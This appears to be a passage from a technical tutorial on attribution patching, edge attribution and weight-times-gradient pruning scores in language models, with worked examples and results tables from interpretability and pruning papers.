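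One example is a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. Exact patching ranked its effect on the IOI task seventh. Attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. A second backward pass can compute the product Hδ in this term without computing the full Hessian.

### From components to connections

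Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. In a language model, each component adds its output to a running sum that later components read. An edge from component u to component v is u's contribution to v's input. Patching the edge changes what v receives from u without changing what u contributes to other components.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge:

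1. Run the clean and counterfactual prompts and store each component's output. This takes two forward passes.
2. Run one backward pass from the scalar target on the clean prompt, and store the gradient with respect to each component's input.
3. For each edge, multiply the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.
4. Keep the highest-scoring edges, patch all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.

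GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges in Zhang and Wang's set-up, so exact patching would need that many forward passes for every pair of prompts.

The EAP score is unreliable wherever the gradient at the clean prompt is close to zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore introduced EAP-IG, a version that uses integrated gradients. It changes only the second step of EAP. It moves the input embeddings from one prompt's values to the other's in Z increments, runs the network forward and backward at each increment, and averages the gradients at every component's input. In Zhang and Wang's timings for 100 examples on GPT-2 Small, EAP took 1.6 seconds and EAP-IG took 4.9.

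There are several ways to choose what moves along the path:

| Method | What moves between the prompts | Passes per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | Nothing, since the gradient comes from the clean prompt | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG on inputs | All the prompt embeddings together | About Z forward and Z backward |
| EAP-IG on activations | Activations, one layer at a time | About Z forward and Z backward for each layer |
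| Path for a single head | One head's activation | Z forward and Z backward for each head |
| Exact patching | One component or edge, in a single jump | 1 forward for each component or edge, plus the original runs |

Of the paths in the table, only the one for a single head is guaranteed to converge to the exact effect of patching that head, because nothing else moves independently. When all the embeddings move together, the scores also include part of the interactions between components. EAP-IG on inputs makes a further approximation by multiplying the average gradient by the total change in activations. This product is not an exact integral, because the activations need not follow a straight line even though the embeddings do.

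The single-head path is also impractical. Zhang and Wang calculate that taking ten steps for each head of Llama-3.1-8B requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. Exact patching of the same heads needs about a tenth as many passes, all of them forward. A single-head path is therefore useful for checking the theory but makes little sense as a substitute for the ablation.

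### Knowledge neurons

Researchers applied integrated gradients to neurons before they applied them to edges. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has one set of weights that detects a pattern and another that adds a vector to the running sum. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang and colleagues describe the common view of these layers as memories, in which a neuron's first set of weights acts as a key and its second as the stored value.

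In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues used this view to look for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They masked the answer in a factual sentence and integrated the gradient of the correct word's probability as neuron activations rose from zero to their actual values. They counted neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of a fact as its knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero tended to lower the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations tended to raise it.

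In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues called the idea an oversimplification at best. The same method also located neurons for grammatical patterns, such as agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. Changing the neurons shifted probabilities, but often not enough to change the model's answer. The original ablations support the claim that the neurons located for facts influence factual answers. Showing that they store those facts requires other evidence, because a neuron can affect an answer without holding the information behind it.

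### How much the path adds

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) left it unclear whether attribution patching and its refinements are accurate enough. Later tests suggest that taking gradients along a path usually reduces the error, though the reduction varies widely between models and tasks, and the resulting circuit is sometimes slightly worse.

The broadest comparison is by Mueller and colleagues. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and patch everything outside each circuit with counterfactual activations. Faithfulness is

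[M(circuit) − M(empty)] / [M(full model) − M(empty)]

where "empty" means that every component is patched. It is 1 when the circuit matches the full model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better, and random circuits score about 0.7. EAP-IG here uses five steps and moves the input embeddings.

| Task and model | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG |
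|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | – | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
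| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG is better in four rows, equal in four and worse in three. Most of its advantage comes from Qwen on the IOI task. Without that row, EAP's average distance would be slightly lower than EAP-IG's, 0.068 against 0.073.

The path helps more consistently on the benchmark's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve. This area is larger for circuits that perform the task better, even when they outperform the full model. EAP-IG scores higher than EAP in all eleven cases, with a large gap for Gemma on IOI (3.20 to 1.29) and a small one for Llama on multiple choice (1.05 to 1.00). The benchmark selects edges by their signed scores for this measure, but by the absolute values of those scores for the distance measure. The path may therefore help most in separating edges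 that support the answer from edges that oppose it.

Exact patching did much worse than either estimate on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran the slow exact method on fewer examples and because it measures each edge alone, while the test patches many edges together. A good circuit score is therefore weak evidence that a method predicts the effects of single ablations well.

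The baseline could matter more than the path. When EAP used average activations instead of counterfactual ones to score edges for GPT-2 on IOI, the distance rose from 0.03 to 0.29. The test patches in counterfactual activations, so scores based on average activations estimated the effect of a different intervention.

For the effects of single heads, the better evidence comes from Zhang and Wang, who compared one gradient with a ten-step path for each head. Their error measure takes the five heads with the largest true effects and divides the average error by the range of true effects. Each cell gives the error with one gradient, then with the path:

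| Model | IOI | Later year | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 18.1% → 3.3% | 44.1% → 33.0% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% → 17.3% | 35.7% → 24.6% | 68.7% → 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% → 3.2% | – | 41.6% → 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% → 6.6% | – | 51.7% → 40.6% |

In the "later year" task, the model is given the year a war began and should complete the sentence with a later year for its end. Using the path reduced the error in all nine cases, by more than three quarters for GPT-2 and Qwen on IOI but by 7% for Pythia on factual completion.

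The remaining errors are puzzling, since a path for a single head should converge to the exact effect. Too few steps can't fully explain them, because on IOI with Pythia, 35 steps gave an error of 18.5%, slightly worse than ten steps. The score and the patch may not have matched exactly, or numerical problems may have remained, so the improvements are more informative than the absolute errors.

For some activations, a path can improve only slightly on a single gradient. Zhang and Wang found median errors of about 33 to 35% for neurons patched before their activation function, but only 4 to 6% for neurons patched after it. Patching after the function skips the neuron's own nonlinearity, and a second-order correction there reduced the error by only 2 to 7%.

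A single gradient can also fail almost completely to predict the results of exact patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. In one, π0.5, attribution patching had no significant correlation with exact patching (r = 0.089). It predicted that changing the direction in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. A good correlation in one model therefore may not hold in another.

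A method can estimate individual effects poorly and still be useful for finding circuits, because it only has to rank the important edges near the top, even if their scores are wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, reported a weak relationship between EAP scores and the effects measured by exact patching (R² = 0.27). EAP still outperformed an automated search that relied on real interventions.

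Multiplying by the displacement also appears to matter. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the size of their weight gradients, without multiplying by a displacement. On six tasks, this ranking did little better than chance and worse than EAP, whether or not EAP used a path. However, a more elaborate method that searched for directions shared by the gradients of paraphrased prompts did about as well as EAP without needing counterfactual prompts, so the gradients contained useful information that their size did not capture.

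Other methods achieve some of the path's benefit with less computation. *RelP* (2025), for example, replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation and reports circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. Relevance propagation lacks implementation invariance, one of the axioms that integrated gradients satisfies, so a method can break an axiom and still predict the effects of interventions well.

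The extra computation can also be used for real ablations. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the unmeasured neurons. They use the remaining computation to check the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

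With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates. It also had lower error than a path for each neuron at the settings tested. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14 to 18%. A related correction, learned from earlier prompts and applied to average effects over many new ones, was less dependable. It cut the error on factual completion by 75 to 79% in two models but raised the error on IOI by 52% in one of them.

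## Weight times gradient: what the product measures

For setting a weight w to zero, the first-order estimate multiplies the displacement, −w, by the slope of the loss L:

L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The right-hand side is the signed weight-times-gradient score. A positive score predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss on the chosen response, so the weight supports that response. A negative score predicts a lower loss, so the weight works against the response. Scoring every weight in a model takes about as much computation as one training step on the same text.

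Papers differ on the sign of the score. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign, so its negative scores mark the weights that help to produce a response. In this section, a positive score means that removing the weight should raise the loss.

In the one-parameter toy model, θ = 3 and the slope on an observation y is θ − y. For y = 4, the slope is −1 and the score is +3. For y = 2, the slope is 1 and the score is −3. Setting θ to zero raises both losses, by 7.5 and 1.5 respectively, because curvature adds 4.5 to each score.

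### Origins in network pruning

The score comes from pruning, which removes weights or neurons to make a network smaller and faster. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) traces the idea to Mozer, who in 1988 proposed placing gates after the layers to be pruned. A gate multiplies the signal by 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to the gate estimates the effect of closing it. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka et al., 2020) gives the score of the resulting algorithm, Skeletonization, as −w · ∂L/∂w.

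Optimal Brain Damage, a method that Yann LeCun and colleagues published in 1989, dropped this term. After training, the slope of the average training loss is close to zero, so the method scores each weight by the curvature term ½w²H, where H is the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian. *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes that this reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because the text used to score the weights usually lies outside the training data and the slope on that text is not zero. The reasoning is even weaker when the loss covers a single behaviour, because training reduces the average loss over many kinds of text.

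The best-known modern version is SNIP, which Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, derive from an on/off switch. They multiply each weight wⱼ by a switch cⱼ, which is 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent. If the switch can also take values in between, the chain rule gives its slope at cⱼ = 1:

∂L/∂cⱼ = wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ

SNIP takes the absolute value of this slope, divides it by the total over all weights, and keeps the connections with the highest scores. The division doesn't affect the ranking.

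Lee and colleagues apply the score before training, when the weights are still random and it hardly matters whether a connection raises or lowers the current loss. They argue for keeping any connection with a strong effect so that training can use it. This is a good reason to ignore the sign in an untrained network, but it doesn't apply to a trained language model in which some weights support a behaviour and others suppress it.

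Pruning for speed removes the lowest-scoring weights, with the aim of leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers looking for the weights behind a behaviour also do the reverse, removing the highest-scoring weights to test which ones matter.

### Weight size, gradient size and Wanda

In a linear layer y = Wx, the weight Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. For a single token, its gradient is xⱼ · δᵢ, where δᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to output i. The signed score is therefore

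−Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ · δᵢ

Simpler criteria use only some of these three factors. Weight size uses only the weight, while gradient size uses the input and the slope. Wanda, a pruning method for language models, uses the weight and the input but not the slope. The table lists four weights with different inputs and outputs, ignoring all signs.

| Weight | W | x | δ | Weight size | Gradient size | Wanda | Weight times gradient |
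|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Each criterion ranks a different weight highest. Weight size ranks A highest, although its input and gradient are modest. Wanda ranks B highest, although its strong signal has little effect on the loss. Gradient size ranks C highest because a small change to it would affect the loss a lot, but C is already so close to zero that removing it changes its value very little. The product of weight and gradient ranks D highest.

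Gradient size alone measures the effect of adding the same tiny amount to each weight. Lee and colleagues warn against confusing this with the slope for the switch, which measures the effect of changing each weight by the same fraction.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda because weight size works badly in these models. A few of a large model's internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight attached to one of them can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere. The Wanda score is

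|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all tokens. Removing the weight changes output i at each token by Wᵢⱼ times the input there, so the score is exactly the size of the change in the layer's output. It requires only a forward pass. As Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, put the distinction, Wanda tracks the change in a layer's output and SNIP tracks the change in the loss. Wanda is exact for one weight, but a large change in a layer's output may have little effect on the answer.

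Sun and colleagues compare Wanda scores only within a row, meaning among the weights that feed the same output. This worked better in language models than comparing weights across a whole layer, though they saw no benefit in image classifiers. For a single token, the slope δᵢ is the same for every weight in a row, so Wanda and the absolute weight-times-gradient score rank those weights identically. Over many tokens, the rankings can differ because Wanda sums squares, which avoids the cancellation that can occur when the gradient sums positive and negative contributions.

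The two scores often select many of the same weights. *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used Wanda, SNIP and a method of its own to find safety-related weights in small matrices added to a Llama model during fine-tuning. Each method selected about 30% of the weights, so two random selections would overlap by about 0.3, but the actual overlap was always above 0.6. The safety repair took 122 seconds with Wanda, which needs no backward pass, and 387 with SNIP. *ConceptPrune* (2024) adapts Wanda to diffusion models, where it saves time in the same way.

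### Signed or absolute, before or after averaging

A score usually summarises many examples. The toy model's parameter has a score of +3 on the observation 4 and −3 on the observation 2, and the average depends on how one treats the signs:

| Procedure | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average the signed scores | 0 | Change in the average loss |
| Average, then take the absolute value | 0 | Size of the change in the average loss |
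| Take absolute values, then average | 3 | Average size of the change on one example |
| Square, then average | 9 | Average squared change on one example |

The signed average is zero because θ = 3 is the best single prediction for 2 and 4, so the slope of the average loss is zero there. After complete training, the signed average is zero for any weight if the scores come from the training data. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) points out that the scores still vary between examples when their mean is zero. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The average absolute value therefore measures how strongly the examples push the weight up or down. In the paper's tests on image networks, pruning by absolute change gave better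 accuracy than pruning by signed change.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, scored whole attention heads and found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging, since large positive and negative scores from different examples would otherwise cancel. Wei and colleagues do the same for single weights and call the result the SNIP score. But Lee and colleagues' original SNIP formula takes the absolute value after computing the gradient of the average loss, as does the "Taylor importance" in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025). The same weight can therefore have a SNIP score of 0 under Lee and colleagues' formula and 3 under Wei and colleagues'.

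Batch size can make the same difference. Lee and colleagues suggest accumulating the scores over several batches when memory is short. The toy model's parameter gets an average score of 3 if each batch contains one example, but 0 if both examples are in the same batch. A paper that uses absolute values should therefore report the batch size as well as the order of the steps.

The average of signed scores is easier to compute than the average of absolute scores, which requires a separate gradient for every example. Orgad and colleagues take the gradient of the average loss over the whole dataset and multiply it by the weights once, which gives exactly the average of the signed scores of the individual examples.

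Whether to use signed or absolute scores depends on their purpose. Weakening a behaviour requires the sign, because an absolute score ranks weights that suppress the behaviour alongside weights that support it, and removing the suppressors could strengthen it. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign when they score weights on harmful responses, and exclude the suppressors from pruning. They use absolute scores on ordinary tasks that the model should still perform, where a large change in either direction is a reason not to prune a weight.

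Taking the absolute value of each example's score doesn't prevent contributions from different response tokens from canceling within that example. This cancellation affects both weight scores and prompt-token scores. Avoiding it would take a separate backward pass for each response token.

The same choice arises when scoring a group of weights, such as all those that feed one neuron. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) compare squaring the sum of the weights' scores with summing their squares. For two weights with scores of +3 and −3, the results are 0 and 18. Squaring the sum is equivalent to putting a gate on the neuron, so it estimates the effect of removing the whole group. For large groups, however, this estimate correlated very poorly with the measured effect. They attribute this to average gradients being close to zero after training.

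### Sensitivity to proportional change

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, show that the product is also a gradient in its own right. Let u = log|w| be the logarithm of a non-zero weight's size. A small change in u changes w by w times that amount, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂u = w · ∂L/∂w

The signed score is the negative of this gradient. Equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage changes, so the score measures sensitivity to proportional change. If a weight grows by a small fraction ε, the loss changes by about −ε times the score. In the toy model with y = 4, a 1% increase takes θ from 3 to 3.03 and should lower the loss by 0.03, while the true decrease is 0.02955.

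Datta and colleagues extend this to all the weights together. Suppose every weight may change by its own small fraction, and the squares of these fractions must sum to r². To first order, the loss can rise by at most r times the length of the vector of scores. For two weights with scores of 3 and −4, the length is 5. With r = 0.01, the loss can rise by up to 0.05, which happens when the first weight shrinks by 0.6% and the second grows by 0.8%.

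This result is exact in the limit of small changes, but zeroing a weight is a 100% decrease. On the logarithmic scale, that step is infinitely long because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as the weight approaches zero. The logarithmic interpretation therefore explains what the score measures at the current weights, but does not guarantee that the score predicts the effect of removing one.

The experiments are consistent with this reading. Datta and colleagues zeroed about 1,500 of a Llama model's roughly 3 billion weights, and its performance on most tasks fell close to zero whether they chose the weights with the highest scores or the lowest. Zeroing the same number chosen by weight or gradient alone did less damage. The lowest scores predict that zeroing those weights will reduce the loss, so the product identified weights to which the model was sensitive but did not correctly predict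 the direction of the effect.

### Adding up rows and columns

Weight scores are closely related to the activation scores of the previous section. For a linear layer applied to several tokens t, the gradient of a weight adds up over the tokens:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ xₜⱼ · ∂L/∂yₜᵢ

Multiply by Wᵢⱼ and sum over the inputs j. The weights and inputs combine into the output yₜᵢ, which leaves

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ yₜᵢ · ∂L/∂yₜᵢ

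Summing over the outputs i instead combines the weights and the output slopes into the slope at the input:

Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σₜ xₜⱼ · ∂L/∂xₜⱼ

So the products in a row sum to the output times its gradient, and the products in a column sum to the input times its gradient. The input's gradient covers only the path through this layer, since other layers may use the same input. When both sides are negated, each identity equates two estimates of the same intervention's effect. Zeroing a row of weights sets that output to zero at every token (if there is no bias term), and zeroing a column removes the input's effect on the layer.

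Take one token with inputs 2 and 1, weights of 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and −1 in the second, and output slopes of −1 and 1. The outputs are 4 and 5, and the signed scores are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Output 2 | −6 | 1 | −5 | 7 |
| Sum | −4 | 3 | −1 | |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 3 | | 11 |

The score for setting output 2 to zero is −5 × 1 = −5, which equals the sum of the second row. The absolute values in that row sum to 7, which doesn't match any activation score. Activation scores can't be recovered from absolute weight scores, because taking absolute values discards the signs that determine how much the weight scores cancel.

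Weight scores divide an activation's score among the connections that produce it, but they combine the contributions from all tokens. They can show that the connection from input 1 to output 2 matters, but not at which word of the prompt.

Tanaka and colleagues prove the identities for a hidden neuron and show that, with ReLU, the products for the weights and bias entering a neuron have the same sum as those for the weights leaving it. This follows because a ReLU's output equals its slope times its input. In a simple ReLU network without biases, every layer therefore has the same total. If one layer has 1,000 times as many weights as another, its average score is 1,000 times smaller, so a pruning method that compares scores across the whole network removes weights mostly from the largest layers. It may delete an entire layer and leave the network untrainable.

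Most current language models use other activation functions, so this equality doesn't hold for every layer. It partly holds in the gated feed-forward layers of models such as Llama, where each neuron multiplies a linear signal by a second signal that has passed through a nonlinear function. The weights that produce the linear signal and the neuron's outgoing weights still have equal sums, because doubling either group has the same effect on the neuron's contribution. The row and column identities hold in any linear layer.

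More generally, the sum of w · ∂L/∂w over any group of weights is the slope of the loss as they all grow by the same percentage. Tanaka and colleagues give a case where this slope gives no information about the effect of removing the weights. Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's signal to a standard size, so doubling all the incoming weights does not change the output, and their scores must sum to zero even though the neuron may be essential.

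### The same function written with different weights

Two sets of weights can define exactly the same network function. Janik and Byra (2026), in *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification*, mention two reasons: one can reorder the neurons in a layer, or rescale them. Reordering is harmless, since each score moves with its weight. Rescaling multiplies the weights entering a ReLU neuron by a positive number and divides the weights leaving it by the same number. For the network v · ReLU(u · x) with x = 1, whose output is 6, rescaling by 10 gives:

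| Version | u | v | Gradient for u | Gradient for v | Product for u | Product for v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Rescaled | 20 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 6 |

The gradients here are those of the output. Rescaling the weights without changing the function can reverse the rankings by weight size and by gradient size, but the product of each weight and its gradient stays the same. If a weight becomes ten times larger, its gradient must become ten times smaller. The product is the slope of the output against log|w|, and rescaling only adds a constant to log|w|, which doesn't affect the slope.

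This rescaling also doesn't change Wanda's rankings within a row. The scores of the weights entering the neuron all grow by the same factor. The weights leaving it shrink, but their input grows by the same factor, so their scores stay the same.

Rotation is more troublesome. An attention head reads a vector from each token through its value matrix V, averages the results using its attention weights, and writes the average to the running sum through its output matrix O. Michel and colleagues write the head's output as

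O · Σₜ αₜ V xₜ

where αₜ is the attention weight on token t. For a rotation matrix R, replace V with RV and O with ORᵀ. The product ORᵀRV equals OV, because a rotation followed by its reverse does nothing. The attention weights come from other matrices, so the head computes the same function as before.

A small example is an attention head with one input, one output and two internal dimensions. The input is 1, and all the attention is on one token. The output is then v₁o₁ + v₂o₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the value weights and o₁ and o₂ are the output weights. With the output as the scalar target, each weight times its gradient is the amount by which the output would fall if that weight were zero. Both weights in a pair have the same score, which is v₁o₁ for the first pair and v₂o₂ for the second.

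| Version | Value weights | Output weights | Scores of the two value weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Rotated one way | 4 and 3 | 0.4 and 2.8 | 1.6 and 8.4 | 10 |
| Rotated the other way | 4 and −3 | 2.8 and 0.4 | 11.2 and −1.2 | 10 |

The three versions always give the same output, but the first value weight gets all the credit in one and 16% in another. In the last version, the second value weight lowers the output. The output is linear in each weight, so these scores contain no approximation error. Zeroing the first value weight lowers the output by 10, 1.6 or 11.2, depending on the version, because it removes a different direction in the head's internal space each time.

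The signed sum is the same in all three versions because it measures the effect of scaling up the whole value matrix by a small percentage, and rotation doesn't change that effect. The sum of absolute values is 10 in the first two versions and 12.4 in the third. In larger heads, each column of the value matrix also keeps its signed sum, because that sum equals an input times its gradient, which doesn't depend on the head's internal coordinates. The rows of the output matrix keep theirs for the same reason. The same rewriting works in models such as Llama 3.1, where several heads share a value matrix, if all of those heads' output matrices rotate together.

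Integrated gradients and gradient times input don't have this problem when they score a prompt. They satisfy implementation invariance, so they assign each word the same credit in every version of the head. Implementation invariance doesn't extend to weight scores, because after a rotation the loss is a different function of the weights, and the number stored in a given position no longer has the same role.

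Janik and Byra store each image as the weights of a small network and train a second network to classify images from those weights. To explain a classification, they multiply each weight by the gradient of a class's logit and take the absolute value. Because the small network's weights are the classifier's inputs, the method is also gradient times input. Rewriting the classifier to compute the same function in a different way would therefore not change the scores, but rewriting the small network would, even if it produced exactly the same image.

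The number of weights that must be zeroed to remove a behaviour from a language model therefore depends partly on how the model is stored. A rotated copy would produce the same outputs for every prompt, but zeroing the same number of its highest-scoring weights could have a different effect.

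## When zeroing a weight does not do what the score predicts

A weight-times-gradient score uses only the slope at the weight's current value, which may be far from zero. Four small models show how far off the prediction can be.

### Four misleading scores

The one-parameter model trained on the observations 1, 2 and 6 settles at θ = 3, where its average loss is lowest. The slope there is zero, so the score is 0. But the model still needs the parameter, since setting θ to zero raises the average loss from 2.33 to 6.83. The whole increase of 4.5 comes from curvature, which is 1 in this model: ½ × 3² × 1 = 4.5.

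A weight also scores 0 when small changes to it don't affect the output. In min(1, wx), with w = 2 and x = 1, changing w slightly leaves the output at its cap of 1, but setting w to zero lowers the output to 0.

Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, causes a smoother version of this problem in language models. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The correct one has a logit of 7, produced by a weight of 7 and an input of 1, and the other has a logit of 0. The model gives the correct token a probability p of 99.91%, so its loss is 0.0009. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −(1 − p), or −0.00091, so the score predicts that zeroing the weight will increase the loss by 7 × 0.00091, or about 0.006. With the weight at zero, both tokens have a probability of one half and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The true increase is 0.692, more than 100 times the prediction.

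The error here depends on the choice of scalar target. The log-odds of the correct token equal the weight times the input, so they are linear in the weight, and a first-order estimate correctly predicts that zeroing it will lower them by 7. In a real network the logits are not linear in the weights, so using log-odds as the target removes only the part of the error that comes from softmax.

The factor 1 − p makes tokens with p near 1 count for little in an average over many tokens. For any single token, the factor is the same for every weight, so it doesn't change how that token's scores rank the weights.

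The last model is min(1, w₁ + w₂), with both weights at 1. Both scores are 0, and both are correct, because the output stays at 1 when either weight alone is zeroed. Zeroing both weights lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the sum of their scores wrongly predicts no change.

### Correcting for curvature

For a single weight, the second-order estimate is

L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w + ½w² · ∂²L/∂w²

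*Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, kept only the second term, since the first is close to zero after training. It also assumed that the loss was nearly quadratic and that removing several weights changes the loss by the sum of their separate effects, which allowed it to ignore the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. The network had about 2,600 parameters, so the full Hessian had more than 6 million entries. Computing only the diagonal takes about as much computation as a gradient.

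Le Cun and colleagues compared the predictions with real deletions on a network that recognised handwritten digits, deleting the lowest-scoring parameters first. The summed scores matched the measured rise in the loss until about 800 parameters, or 30%, were gone. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed the gap to interactions between weights, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which matter more when the deleted weights are large. The approximation may fail much sooner for someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because they delete the highest-scoring parameters.

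Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the off-diagonal entries. They found that these were large in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes one weight and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. Near a minimum of a quadratic loss, the smallest possible increase from removing weight q is

½ · w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

where [H⁻¹]_qq is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian.

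For example, three weights might each equal 1. The first two have curvatures of 1 and an off-diagonal Hessian entry of 0.9 between them, so they have almost the same effect. The third has a curvature of 0.5 and doesn't interact with the others.

| Weight | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Optimal Brain Damage removes weight 3. Optimal Brain Surgeon removes weight 1 or 2 and increases the other from 1 to 1.9, which raises the loss by only 0.095. Both sets of scores are exact, but they describe different interventions. Setting weight 1 to zero raises the loss by 0.5 if the other weights stay fixed, and by 0.095 only if weight 2 compensates. The lower figure is a good guide for shrinking a network, but it understates what weight 1 contributes to the network as it stands.

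Adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for a deletion helped a great deal when shrinking networks. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In one trained version, deleting the smallest weight, or the one chosen by Optimal Brain Damage, left the network unable to learn XOR, even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest, which brought the error back to zero without retraining. On three benchmark logic problems, it matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights while keeping 14, 15 and 4.

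The computation grows with the square of the number of weights, so the full method is infeasible for a language model. Compression methods still use its ideas. Datta and colleagues cite GPTQ, which stores weights at lower precision and uses a second-order objective to limit the harm. *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (2024) uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to score weights for general knowledge. It assumes that pretraining has brought models such as LLaMA to a local minimum, an assumption that is unlikely to hold for the loss on a single behaviour.

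Adding a curvature term corrects the estimate in only the first of the four examples. The two capped functions are flat where the term is computed, so their second derivatives are also zero and their estimates don't change. For the confident token, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is about as small as the slope. The curvature term raises the estimate by 0.022 to 0.029, but the true increase is 0.692.

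### Why removing few weights can still cause a large error

Shapira and colleagues, who zeroed 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy, computed every score on the original model and then removed all the weights at once. The sum of the scores leaves out two second-order terms:

½ Σ w² H_ww + Σ wv H_wv

The first covers each weight's own curvature, and the second covers interactions between pairs of weights. With 1,000 weights, there are 1,000 curvature terms and 499,500 pairs.

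The score's error can be large even when we zero only 1,000 of a model's billions of weights. Shapira and colleagues explain that the error depends on how strongly the loss curves in the direction of the change, and a change to a few weights can lie in a highly curved direction.

Imagine a model with 10,000 weights, each equal to 1, whose loss curves in only one direction, with a curvature of 100. If that direction is a single weight, zeroing that weight adds ½ × 100 × 1² = 50 to the loss. If the direction involves all the weights equally, every entry of the Hessian is 0.01, and zeroing one weight adds only 0.005. The cost then grows with the square of the number removed:

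| Weights set to zero | Added by each weight's own curvature | Added by pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

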